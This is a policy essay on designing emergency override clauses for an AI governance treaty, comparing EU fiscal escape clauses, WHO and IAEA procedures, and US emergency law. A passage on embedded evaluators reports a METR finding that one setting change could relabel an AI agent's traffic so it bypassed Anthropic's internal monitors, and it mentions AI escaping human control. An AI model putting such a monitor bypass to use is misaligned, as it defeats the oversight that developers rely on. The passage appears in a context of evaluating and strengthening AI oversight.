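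*Good-faith review* has precedents in the ICJ and the WTO, but both work far too slowly. The transit ruling came about two and a half years after Ukraine's complaint, and the steel rulings came more than four years after the tariffs began. Even a three-month review would be useless against an override, but it could fit inside a notice period, while the departing state was still bound by the limit. The reviewer would check whether a listed event had happened, whether the state had caused it, and whether leaving was a plausible response. If the state failed any of these tests, it might leave anyway, but the other parties would know before the notice period ended that they should withhold chips from it and prepare for a race.

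## The European Union's fiscal escape clauses and their watchdogs

The European Union already has emergency clauses of roughly the kind an AI governance agreement would need. It limits how much member governments may borrow and spend, but lets them exceed those limits in a crisis. The law states the conditions, each permission has an end date, and an independent board comments publicly on how governments use the clauses.

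The limits come from the 1997 Stability and Growth Pact, under which a government should keep its deficit below 3 percent of GDP and its debt below 60 percent, or at least reduce its debt towards that level. Since a reform in 2024, officials have mainly watched *net expenditure*, which is roughly government spending excluding interest, the extra unemployment benefits paid in a recession and a few other items. The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, sets each state a maximum growth rate for this spending several years ahead. A state that breaks the rules can end up in an excessive deficit procedure, as ten had by June 2026. Euro members can also be fined, but the EU has never fined a government for its deficit.

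### Two clauses with different triggers

The European Union has two fiscal escape clauses, though news reports often refer simply to "the escape clause". Articles 25 and 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) contain the current wording of both.

| | General escape clause (Article 25) | National escape clause (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A severe economic downturn in the euro area or the whole Union | Exceptional circumstances outside a state's control that have a major impact on its public finances |
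| Who starts the process | The European Commission, the EU's executive | The state, which asks the Commission to recommend it |
| Who decides | The Council, normally within four weeks | The Council, within four weeks of the Commission's recommendation |
| Who may exceed the limits | Every member state | The state that asked |
| First term | One year | Whatever the Council specifies |
| Extensions | Up to a year each, any number, while the downturn persists | Up to a year each, any number, while the circumstances persist |
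| Role of the European Fiscal Board | Must give an opinion on any extension | None |

Under both clauses, the extra spending must not endanger the sustainability of public finances over the medium term.

Neither trigger has a numerical threshold. Article 25 doesn't specify how deep a downturn must be to count as severe, and "exceptional circumstances" is nearly as vague as the "extraordinary events" of arms treaties. The main protection against abuse is that a government can't exempt itself and has to persuade the Commission and then other countries' ministers.

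That protection is stronger under the national clause, because other governments may have to rescue a euro member that borrows too much and so have a reason to refuse a reckless request. The general clause frees every government at once, so all the ministers voting on it gain room to spend. In the earlier model of a biased declarer, everyone on the declaring body then has a positive *b*.

### The general clause, 2020 to 2023

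The EU adopted an earlier version of the general clause in 2011, with almost the same trigger but no fixed term. On 20 March 2020, as Covid-19 closed much of the European economy, the Commission proposed using the clause, and finance ministers agreed three days later. The trigger was easy to judge because the downturn was so severe, with EU output falling by nearly 6 percent that year.

Ending the clause was harder. In March 2021 the Commission said its main test for doing so would be whether output in the EU or the euro area had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Forecasters expected this by the middle of 2022, so the Commission planned to end the clause after that year. Output recovered sooner, around the end of 2021, yet the clause lasted a year longer than planned.

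The Commission announced the extra year in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, citing the war, energy prices and disrupted supply chains. The law's trigger was a severe downturn, but the Commission's own forecast was for growth of 2.7 percent in 2022 and 2.3 percent in 2023, so it was relying on the risk of a severe downturn. The risks it cited were serious, and a government might well have needed to spend more if Russian gas had stopped that winter.

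The Commission hadn't broken a promise, because it had described the output test as the key part of a wider assessment. But an indicator is weak when the body that announces it can also decide how much weight to give it. The present Article 25 is better because it allows an extension only if the severe downturn persists, so the argument of May 2022 would probably fail today. An AI agreement could likewise put the indicator for ending an emergency in the treaty text, where the declaring body can't reinterpret it during the emergency.

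The clause stayed active until the end of 2023, three years and nine months after ministers invoked it. In July 2024, the Council opened excessive deficit procedures against seven states.

### The national clause, from defence to energy

In March 2025 the Commission invited governments to use the national clause for defence. A state could exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028, provided the extra money went to defence. The general clause was unavailable because there was no severe downturn, so the Commission used the national clause in many countries to deal with a threat that most of Europe shared.

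The Council approved 15 requests that July. By November it had activated the clause for 16 states, according to the European Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness*, and Austria later became the seventeenth. Spain followed on 12 June 2026, as Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility* reported. With so many applicants, the check by other governments weakened, because a minister whose own state had applied had little reason to examine the other requests closely.

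The Russian threat was plausibly both exceptional and outside these states' control, but four years is a long time for an emergency measure. The European Parliament and Council allowed this by setting no maximum for a national clause's first term, although they limited each extension to a year. The clause also works as a transition to lastingly higher defence spending, since the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026) tells governments to use the period until 2028 to make room for it in their budgets. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants the Commission to treat the clause as "a temporary emergency instrument" instead (EESC's *2026 European Semester*).

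The defence clause does have a good audit rule. When a state exceeds its spending path, the Commission checks whether a matching rise in defence spending explains the excess. Military spending explained Bulgaria's overshoot in 2025, an EU official said, but other causes, such as civil servants' pay, contributed in 2026. The Commission proposed an excessive deficit procedure for Bulgaria, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. Inspectors could similarly check that the extra computation used under an AI override went into the project that justified it.

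On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed letting states use the defence clause for energy spending as well. The war in the Middle East had pushed up fuel prices, and the Commission reasoned that spending to reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels would "contribute to Europe's security and defence". States could spend up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year on such measures from 2026 to 2028, with a total limit of 0.6 percent. This spending would count towards the clause's existing limit of 1.5 percent of GDP.

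Estonia and Latvia had already used their full 1.5 percent on defence. To treat states equally, the Commission proposed letting those in that position exceed the limit if they could show that their finances remained sustainable. The overall cap stayed in place for the other states, but the Commission was willing to make an exception even to a numerical limit once some states had reached it.

The trigger requires both an exceptional circumstance and a major impact on a state's public finances. A defender of the change could say that the war met the first condition, but the second would have been harder to show. Governments' emergency energy measures had so far cost about 0.1 percent of the EU's GDP, compared with 2.2 percent in the energy crisis of 2022. Adding energy to a clause that was already active may have avoided an awkward argument about whether the new emergency was big enough.

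The European Commission issued detailed guidance on 17 August. Only measures decided after 28 February, the day of the attack on Iran, could qualify, according to its *Commission adopts guidance on fiscal flexibility for energy security measures* (2026). States had to submit a list of measures and their estimated costs, and the Council had to approve each request. Nuclear power, electricity grids and renewables were eligible, but fossil-fuel subsidies and measures aimed only at cushioning high prices were not, according to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026).

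By mid-September only Italy and Greece had applied. Analysts quoted in Euractiv's *Crise énergétique : les craintes du marché obligataire entravent les plans de l'UE* attributed this to the bond market, where governments' borrowing costs had reached their highest level since 2008. A Commission spokesperson said instead that some states could pay for such measures within their normal limits. Some officials thought the plan had already achieved its main political aim of placating Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, after she criticised the Commission's response to the war. If they are right, the emergency was widened partly to satisfy one important government.

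The two applicants soon asked for further help, and euro-area ministers gave their requests a mixed reception on 8 October. The Dutch were "tired" of the debate, while Spain was more open to it (Torbidoni (2026), in *Richiesta di altra flessibilità indigesta all'Eurogruppo*). Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said that the EU could not keep creating new kinds of flexibility (Gaveas (2026), in *Eurogroup*).

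The Commission had by then assessed both states' energy requests favourably, but the Council had not yet approved them (Enikos, *Eurogroup*, 2026). The next day, Greece's finance minister announced that EU ministers had approved Greece's request. In *«Πράσινο φως» για μείωση της τιμής στα καύσιμα από το ECOFIN*, Fourlis (2026) presented this as approval of cheaper fuel, although the August guidance excludes fossil-fuel subsidies. It isn't clear how cheaper fuel is compatible with that exclusion, but Greek voters could easily have concluded that the clause was being used to fund what it was supposed to exclude.

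A government could take the same route under an AI settlement. Suppose the president in the earlier example wins an override to train one defensive model, then asks to extend it to chip research because better chips also contribute to security. Each addition may sound reasonable. A treaty could require the declaring body to find, for each new purpose, that the full trigger is met, and count all the purposes against one fixed limit on computation.

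### Watchdogs that advise

The European Fiscal Board is a panel of five economists who evaluate how the EU applies its fiscal rules and advise on budget policy. The European Commission appoints them after consulting the European Parliament and the Council. The Board must give an opinion before the Council extends the general clause, but it has no formal say when the Council first invokes it. Article 26, which covers the national clause, does not mention the Board, so the Board comments on that clause under its general task of advising and evaluating.

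The Board conditionally approved using the national clause for defence in 2025 because it saw a clear policy emergency, but it opposed extending the clause to energy. Pieter Hasekamp, its chair, called the proposed extension a "bad signal" that weakened the pact's credibility, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*. He objected that it implied officials could reinterpret the rules whenever a particular crisis broke out. He also found the geopolitical case less obvious than for defence and worried about adding public spending while inflation was rising.

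The Board had approved the earlier step, so it was hard to dismiss Hasekamp as an opponent of all exceptions. He also spoke early, on 10 June, a week after the proposal and two months before the guidance. But the August guidance kept the June caps, and the Commission went on to back both requests.

National fiscal councils do similar work in most EU countries. They produce or check the economic forecasts behind the budget and assess whether the government is following its fiscal rules. Under common principles that the Commission published in 2012, they should also judge publicly whether circumstances justify triggering, extending or exiting an escape clause in national budget law. The government must then *comply or explain*, which means following the council's assessment or stating publicly why it won't. Under the 2024 reform, it has two months to do so.

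A duty to explain does little to constrain a government unless someone else reacts to the explanation. In September 2022 the British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from its fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Its borrowing costs jumped, and it dropped most of the cuts within weeks. Investors had other worries, and strains in pension funds made the rise worse, but investors also took the missing forecast as a sign that the government preferred not to have its figures checked.

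Governments can also get rid of an awkward council. When Hungary's council, chaired by George Kopits (now a member of the European Fiscal Board), criticised the budget in 2010, the government cut off its funding and replaced it. Parliament needs the new council's consent to pass a budget while public debt is above half of GDP, a power that hardly any other council has. But a veto is of little use if the people holding it owe their positions to the side they are meant to restrain. Two of the council's three members are the heads of the central bank and the state audit office, and the country's president appoints the third. The veto hasn't kept borrowing down. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that Hungary's deficit could reach 7 percent of GDP that year.

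### Whether fiscal councils work

Official budget forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared forecasts with results in 33 countries. Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. Chile, which was an exception, takes two of its main assumptions, trend economic growth and the long-run copper price, from panels of independent experts.

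Frankel and Jesse Schreger then found in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013) that euro area governments were especially optimistic when their deficit was already above 3 percent, because a forecast of rapid improvement made painful cuts look unnecessary. The bias was smaller where an independent institution supplied the forecast. The president has a similar conflict when she judges her own evidence, and the finding suggests that having an independent body make the estimate would help.

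Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reached a similar result in *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019). They studied the budget plans that EU governments submit each year and found that countries with councils made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied better with fiscal rules. Wolf Heinrich Reuter's *When and Why Do Countries Break Their National Fiscal Rules?* (2019) followed 51 rules in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2015. Governments obeyed the rules in only about half of the years, and more often where independent bodies monitored or enforced them.

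The design of a fiscal council seems to matter more than its existence. In *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014), Debrun and Tidiane Kinda found that well-designed councils were associated with better budgets and forecasts. The useful features were independence from politics, a role in preparing or assessing forecasts, an explicit duty to monitor fiscal rules, and a strong presence in public debate.

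Researchers could not assign councils to countries at random in any of these studies, and fiscally careful governments may be more willing to create one. Suppose 20 careful countries obey their rules in 70 percent of years and 20 careless ones in 30 percent, whether or not they have a council. If 15 of the careful countries and 5 of the careless ones set up councils, average compliance will be 60 percent with a council and 40 percent without, even though the councils have no effect.

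The euro area partly avoids this problem because since 2013 EU law has required its members to have independent monitors, whether they wanted them or not. But the law took effect when Europe was recovering from a debt crisis, fiscal rules were stricter and lenders were nervous, and any of these could have improved budgets. Research on fiscal rules has the same difficulty. Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018) and found weaker effects in those that did more to separate causation from correlation.

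The finding on forecasts is easier to believe than the one on compliance because the mechanism is more direct. An independent forecaster replaces one who gains from an optimistic number. To improve compliance, a council has to change how a government responds to bad news, and many other things affect that response.

### How much of this would work for AI

An AI agreement could adopt several parts of the fiscal system with little change. It could have one body analyse a state's request and another decide on it, set a numerical limit on what an emergency permits, and check that the state used its permission for the stated purpose. An adviser who publishes an opinion within a week would also be useful, at least for emergencies that last for months.

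The fiscal clauses depend heavily on public statistics. National statistical offices publish each government's deficit, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, checks the figures, but Greece still misreported its finances for years. In 2009, after a change of government, its official deficit estimate rose from 3.7 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent, and Eurostat later put the true figure at 15.4 percent. The EU then gave Eurostat power to audit national accounts. Nobody publishes comparable figures for training runs, so an AI agreement would need inspectors in place before it could use similar clauses.

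Fiscal mistakes are also easier to correct because they do harm slowly. If the Council wrongly lets a state overspend by 1.5 percent of GDP, later governments can make up the difference. The energy extension took about four months from its announcement to the first reported approval. Even the four weeks that the law allows for a Council decision would be too long for a pause on training, because a thousand H100s could pass the MIRI limit twice in that time, and the result could not be undone by a later budget.

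Bond investors penalize governments independently of any treaty, by charging more to lend to those whose promises they distrust. In 2026 this may have restrained borrowing more than the EU's fiscal rules did. But investors might reward a government that broke an AI pause if they expected its companies to lead the world in AI.

The EU also has a common court. In November 2003, ministers suspended the deficit procedures against France and Germany, and the Commission sued them. The Court of Justice struck down the suspension the following July because the ministers had departed from the procedure in the treaty. But it ruled that it could not annul their failure to adopt the Commission's proposed measures, because that failure was not a decision. In 2005, governments loosened the rules. An AI agreement would start with less, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction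 of the International Court of Justice. Both would have to agree in the treaty itself on who can overrule them.

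## Setting up the body that declares the emergency

A drafter can give the power to declare an emergency to any of four kinds of body. The earlier example, in which the president accuses her rival, is a convenient case for comparing them.

Under a self-judging clause, the party itself declares the emergency. Nobody can delay the president's declaration, but in the earlier model, her private gain from an override would lead her to act on weak alarms.

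With *a political council*, she shows her evidence to other governments' diplomats, who ask their capitals for instructions and then vote. That could take days or weeks. Governments can judge the consequences of an override better than most scientists, but they tend to side with their allies. Where the rules require consensus, as on the two-member Council in the MIRI draft, the accused can block the declaration by voting no.

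*A technical director* is faster. She sends the evidence to one official, whose staff compare it with the chip register and answer within a day or two. But one person is easier to threaten, bribe or replace than a group.

The slowest arrangement is *an expert panel that must confirm the facts before a political body can act*. The panel answers only the factual question, such as whether chips are missing and the site is drawing power. If it answers yes, governments vote on whether the danger justifies an override; otherwise the matter ends there. Requiring both steps can stop a false alarm, but it can also block the response to a real emergency.

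### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines a technical director with an advisory panel. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

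The Director-General first consults the country with the outbreak. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the process continues. The Director-General picks an Emergency Committee from a standing list of experts. The committee then hears the country's case and gives advice, which the Director-General can reject. It also advises during an emergency. In November 2026, it met over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and WHO then updated its recommendations (WHO, 2026). An AI agreement could likewise give the affected country a hearing but no veto.

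The procedure has sometimes been slow. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and in June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, didn't convene the committee until August. She declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents in which officials worried that a declaration might anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved.

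The committee met about Covid-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January to declare an emergency, by which time confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to more than 7,000. An independent review in 2021 concluded that he could have declared one at the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little in the month after the declaration, so the lost week may have mattered less than it seems. Such a delay would matter more under an AI agreement, because a prohibited training run could finish in less than two weeks.

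In July 2022 the committee split over mpox, a viral disease then spreading through dozens of countries, with nine members opposing a declaration and six supporting one. Tedros declared the emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. The same rules applied in 2014, when the Director-General was slower to act than outside experts, which suggests that a system resting on one official depends heavily on who holds the office.

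Tedros's overruling of the experts was tolerable because the declaration gave him little power beyond issuing recommendations, which governments were free to ignore. It would also be reasonably safe to let the director of an AI body send inspectors when the panel is divided, but not to let the director lift a training limit against the panel's advice.

Some members of the Covid-19 committee wanted a middle option between declaring an emergency and doing nothing. Governments instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", in amendments that took effect in September 2025. The Director-General can declare one when a communicable disease already meets the test for an international emergency and requires a faster and broader international response. The disease must also be spreading widely within several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic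 disruption, or be very likely to do so. An AI agreement needs a lower level more than a higher one, so that a director could order an inspection or a short freeze while the panel was still debating.

WHO also has a separate committee that oversees its emergency work. According to WHO, it advises the Director-General but reports its findings to the World Health Assembly, where member states sit. A similar committee under an AI agreement could examine missed emergencies as well as false alarms, since officials who fail to declare an emergency rarely publish a decision that anyone can review.

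### The atomic agency and other people's intelligence

At the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a Board of 35 governments. The Board, not the agency's experts, decides by majority vote whether a state has complied with its inspection agreement. If it finds that the state has not, it must tell the UN Security Council.

Politics affects whether and when the Board makes these findings. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site in 2002, but the Board didn't find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 and took another five months to report it to the Security Council. When South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, the Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea cooperated and its experiments were tiny, which may explain the difference, but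 it was also an American ally.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors and buys satellite photographs, but it has no spies, so it relies partly on tips from member states to find hidden sites. These tips can be accurate. After Israel stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and named a warehouse in Tehran, inspectors took samples there and found particles of processed uranium. But a state that supplies documents may forbid the agency to show them to the accused state, which makes it harder to expose forgeries and also makes genuine documents easier to dismiss.

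A government can steer the International Atomic Energy Agency without telling it anything false. It can report its enemies' sites but not its friends', or withhold a tip until a finding would be most useful to it. Israel bombed a building in Syria in September 2007, and the United States waited until April 2008 to tell the agency that it had been a nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the site, and the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

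The same could easily happen with AI. If the country with the best satellites supplied 18 of the 20 tips in a year, a body that inspected only the sites named in tips would spend most of its time on that country's rivals. It could correct for this by choosing half of the sites it inspects at random from the chip register and the list of large power users. It should also record who supplied each tip and when, and publish the totals each year.

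States can also use a finding for purposes that the Board never approved. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had been preparing the attack for much longer and the finding didn't authorise it, but Iran blamed the agency and suspended cooperation. An AI panel should state with each finding which emergency powers the finding permits and that it permits no others.

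### What outsiders can see inside AI companies

A body that declares AI emergencies would need people inside the laboratories, where some independent evaluators already work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give such evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices.

The first was in March 2026, when one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors entirely. An outsider testing the finished model would have had little chance of discovering this. That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They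 couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down and pledged that Anthropic would host them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic began giving METR ongoing access in October, and OpenAI signed with four assessors in November. The main terms appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

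| Company and assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff with ongoing access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | No company veto; Anthropic can redact within preset categories and decides what falls in them |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
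| OpenAI: METR | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redactions on request; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

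OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. For a crisis clause, the most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't tell the public what it finds in unreleased models. The model that justifies an emergency will probably be one of these. Transluce can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a rival government would have no reason to trust that committee.

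Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential, and a treaty panel would need the same right.

The Anthropic arrangement has already produced the kind of disagreement a declaring body would have to settle. The company's August risk report covered the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this conclusion, which is some evidence of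 its independence. But if the threshold had been a treaty trigger, there would have been no way to settle whose reading prevailed.

Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

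Her reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research would undermine a pause. But the declaring body would have to see everything. In the meantime, it could follow METR in describing the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and whether its conclusions depended on them.

None of these evaluators could help with the president's accusation, because they work at two American companies that invited them, and her rival's secret laboratory would be unlikely to invite them. Charnock and colleagues warn that even at a willing company, evaluators often depend on the developer to tell them that something has happened.

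Government AI institutes also have relevant experts, and governments can compel their companies to cooperate. But Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation each belong to a likely party to the agreement. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive against Claude Fable 5 in June. Governments also choose who runs these institutes, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that the American centre would soon have a new director. The institutes would be more useful as laboratories for the panel. An American and a Chinese institute could run the same agreed test on the same model, and the panel could investigate any differences in their results.

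### Building a panel that neither rival controls

Suppose the panel has nine members. The United States and China each nominate two, and five come from other countries. In a dispute between the United States and China, their four nominees can question witnesses and write dissents, but only the other five vote. This keeps the decision away from anyone whose government would gain from an override. The enforcers who would receive expanded powers shouldn't vote either.

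The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. If one state demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither of those two states takes part in the vote. The United States and China both belong to the convention.

The number of votes required should depend on the power at stake. Assume, for illustration, that each of the five is right 80 percent of the time and that their errors are independent.

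| Votes needed | Real emergencies confirmed | False alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed if one member always votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 6% | 18% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Three of the five votes would suit an inspection, and four would suit an override, but the four-vote rule is easier to obstruct. If a rival controlled one member who always voted no, the panel would confirm only 41 percent of real emergencies under that rule. The members' errors also wouldn't be fully independent, since all five would read the same evidence. Each member should have a substitute, and four voters should be enough for a quorum, so that no one can block a vote by staying away.

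*Appointment and removal* matter because governments have punished inconvenient officials. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, after threatening to withhold its funding. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year, but he didn't get the job back. Panel members should therefore serve one long, non-renewable term, and only an outside tribunal should be able to remove them, and only for misconduct. If the rivals can't agree on the five neutral members, each could strike names from a list of qualified people, and the five could be drawn by lot from the names left.

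States can also put pressure on the body through its *funding*. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and the organisation had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. An AI panel should receive several years' money in advance, with a cap on any one state's share. It could afford good people, since a staff of 100 at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, about the price of 1,300 H100s. METR reported in August that it alone had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

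The staff also need standing access, because the declaring body may not have time to negotiate entry during an emergency. Charnock and colleagues point to American nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident inspectors. They recommend giving AI evaluators the same access as a developer's own senior risk staff, and limiting when evaluators can take jobs at companies they have assessed.

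Finally, the panel should have to *publish its reasons*, including dissents. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditors "verifying" safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If she is right, a panel that announced only "the risk is high" would be asking for trust it hadn't earned. Readers would have to take much less on trust if the panel reported that 1,200 chips were missing and attached the counts. This is also why the panel should rule on narrow facts and leave the wider judgment of danger to a body that has to defend it politically.

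### Would the great powers accept it?

Powerful states may well not accept such a body's authority. The United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations in 2025 and later left WHO, and Scher and colleagues designed their two-member Council around the interests of the United States and China. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker than it looks, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

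Countries would give up less authority to the panel proposed here than to a world court. The panel couldn't order either country to do anything, and its findings would only make available a power that the treaty otherwise withheld. Each rival would also have to accept the panel before knowing whether it would be the accuser or the accused, and the panel would protect each from false accusations by the other. Scher and colleagues expect that their Council might admit other states with leverage over AI development. The panel's neutral members could come from such states, perhaps the Netherlands and Japan, which make equipment that chip factories need. If the rivals still refused, a panel that could only publish findings would be a poor substitute, but other governments could at least compare those findings with the president's account.

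In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the opposite worry, that companies will capture their evaluators. He expects badly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the companies they assess, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

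A treaty could answer the point about authority by making access compulsory. Capture is harder to rule out, and a captured panel could be worse than none. Other governments would be suspicious of the president's accusation if there were no panel, but they might accept it as fact if a captured panel endorsed it, much as investors relied on Andersen's signature. An override should therefore require both the panel's approval and a vote by the council of governments after it has read the reasons. A captured panel could do less harm with inspections, since inspectors sent to an innocent site would probably report that they had found nothing.

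## Making emergency powers end by default

A council can approve an emergency power for good reasons and leave it in force long after those reasons have gone. The drafter therefore has to set a term and decide what happens on its last day if nobody acts. Automatic expiry ends the power without a decision to stop it, which an open-ended power would require.

Whether emergency powers expire or continue by default determines which side has to win a vote. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers of Congress voted to end it, the Senate by 59 to 41, and he vetoed their resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, and the House fell 38 votes short. If the emergency had expired by default, Trump would have needed a majority in each chamber to extend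 it, but majorities in both had voted to end it.

The default matters even more on a body that acts by consensus, such as MIRI's two-member Council. An open-ended power continues until both members agree to end it, while an expiring one lapses unless both agree to renew it. Automatic expiry suits an override, because the state that benefits can't prolong it alone. It suits expanded enforcement powers less well, because a cheating member could let the inspections lapse. Excluding both rivals from the vote would solve most of this problem. Inspectors should also keep the right to return unannounced, because otherwise a cheating state could switch off its project for thirty days and wait for the powers to expire.

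### How long a renewable power lasts

A short term doesn't guarantee a short emergency. Suppose each term lasts *T* days and the declaring body renews the power with probability *r* each time. The first term always runs, the second runs with probability *r*, the third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected length is:

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *r*)

If each 30-day term has a 90 percent chance of being renewed, the average emergency lasts 300 days. Capping emergencies at three terms lowers the average to 30 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 81 days.

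| Chance of each renewal | Expected length with no cap | Expected length with at most three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 days | 53 days |
| 90% | 300 days | 81 days |
| 98% | 1,500 days | 88 days |

A cap makes a large difference only when renewals are routine. Durations also vary widely around the averages. If each monthly renewal has a 90 percent chance of being granted, one emergency in ten ends after its first month, while about 28 percent last more than a year.

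The formula assumes that each renewal is equally likely and independent of earlier ones, which is probably untrue in practice. The danger may fade, making the next renewal less likely, or officials may get used to the power and renew it out of habit.

Emergencies also differ in how likely they are to be renewed. If half of them have a 50 percent chance of renewal and half have a 98 percent chance, the average chance is 74 percent, and the formula gives 115 days. The true average is 780 days, because the half with the higher chance last so long. A drafter who can't estimate *r* is therefore safer with a cap, which limits every emergency to 90 days whatever its chance of renewal.

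### Yearly renewal in the United States

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate inquiry found four obsolete proclamations still in effect. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. The White House's *Letter on the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2022) summarises this rule. Emergency powers therefore expire by default, but the president can renew them alone.

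Under the National Emergencies Act, majorities in both chambers of Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, and the Act guaranteed them a vote, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026). In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, but The Preamble reports that Congress has virtually never done so.

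As a result, 54 emergencies are active by Chachko's count, and Trump added one as recently as August 2026, over the security of the electricity grid. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists the oldest as dating from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. It is still in force, although the hostages came home in January 1981. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* cites the centre's count of 25 emergencies that have lasted at least ten years. In September Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, as he and his predecessors had every year since 2001.

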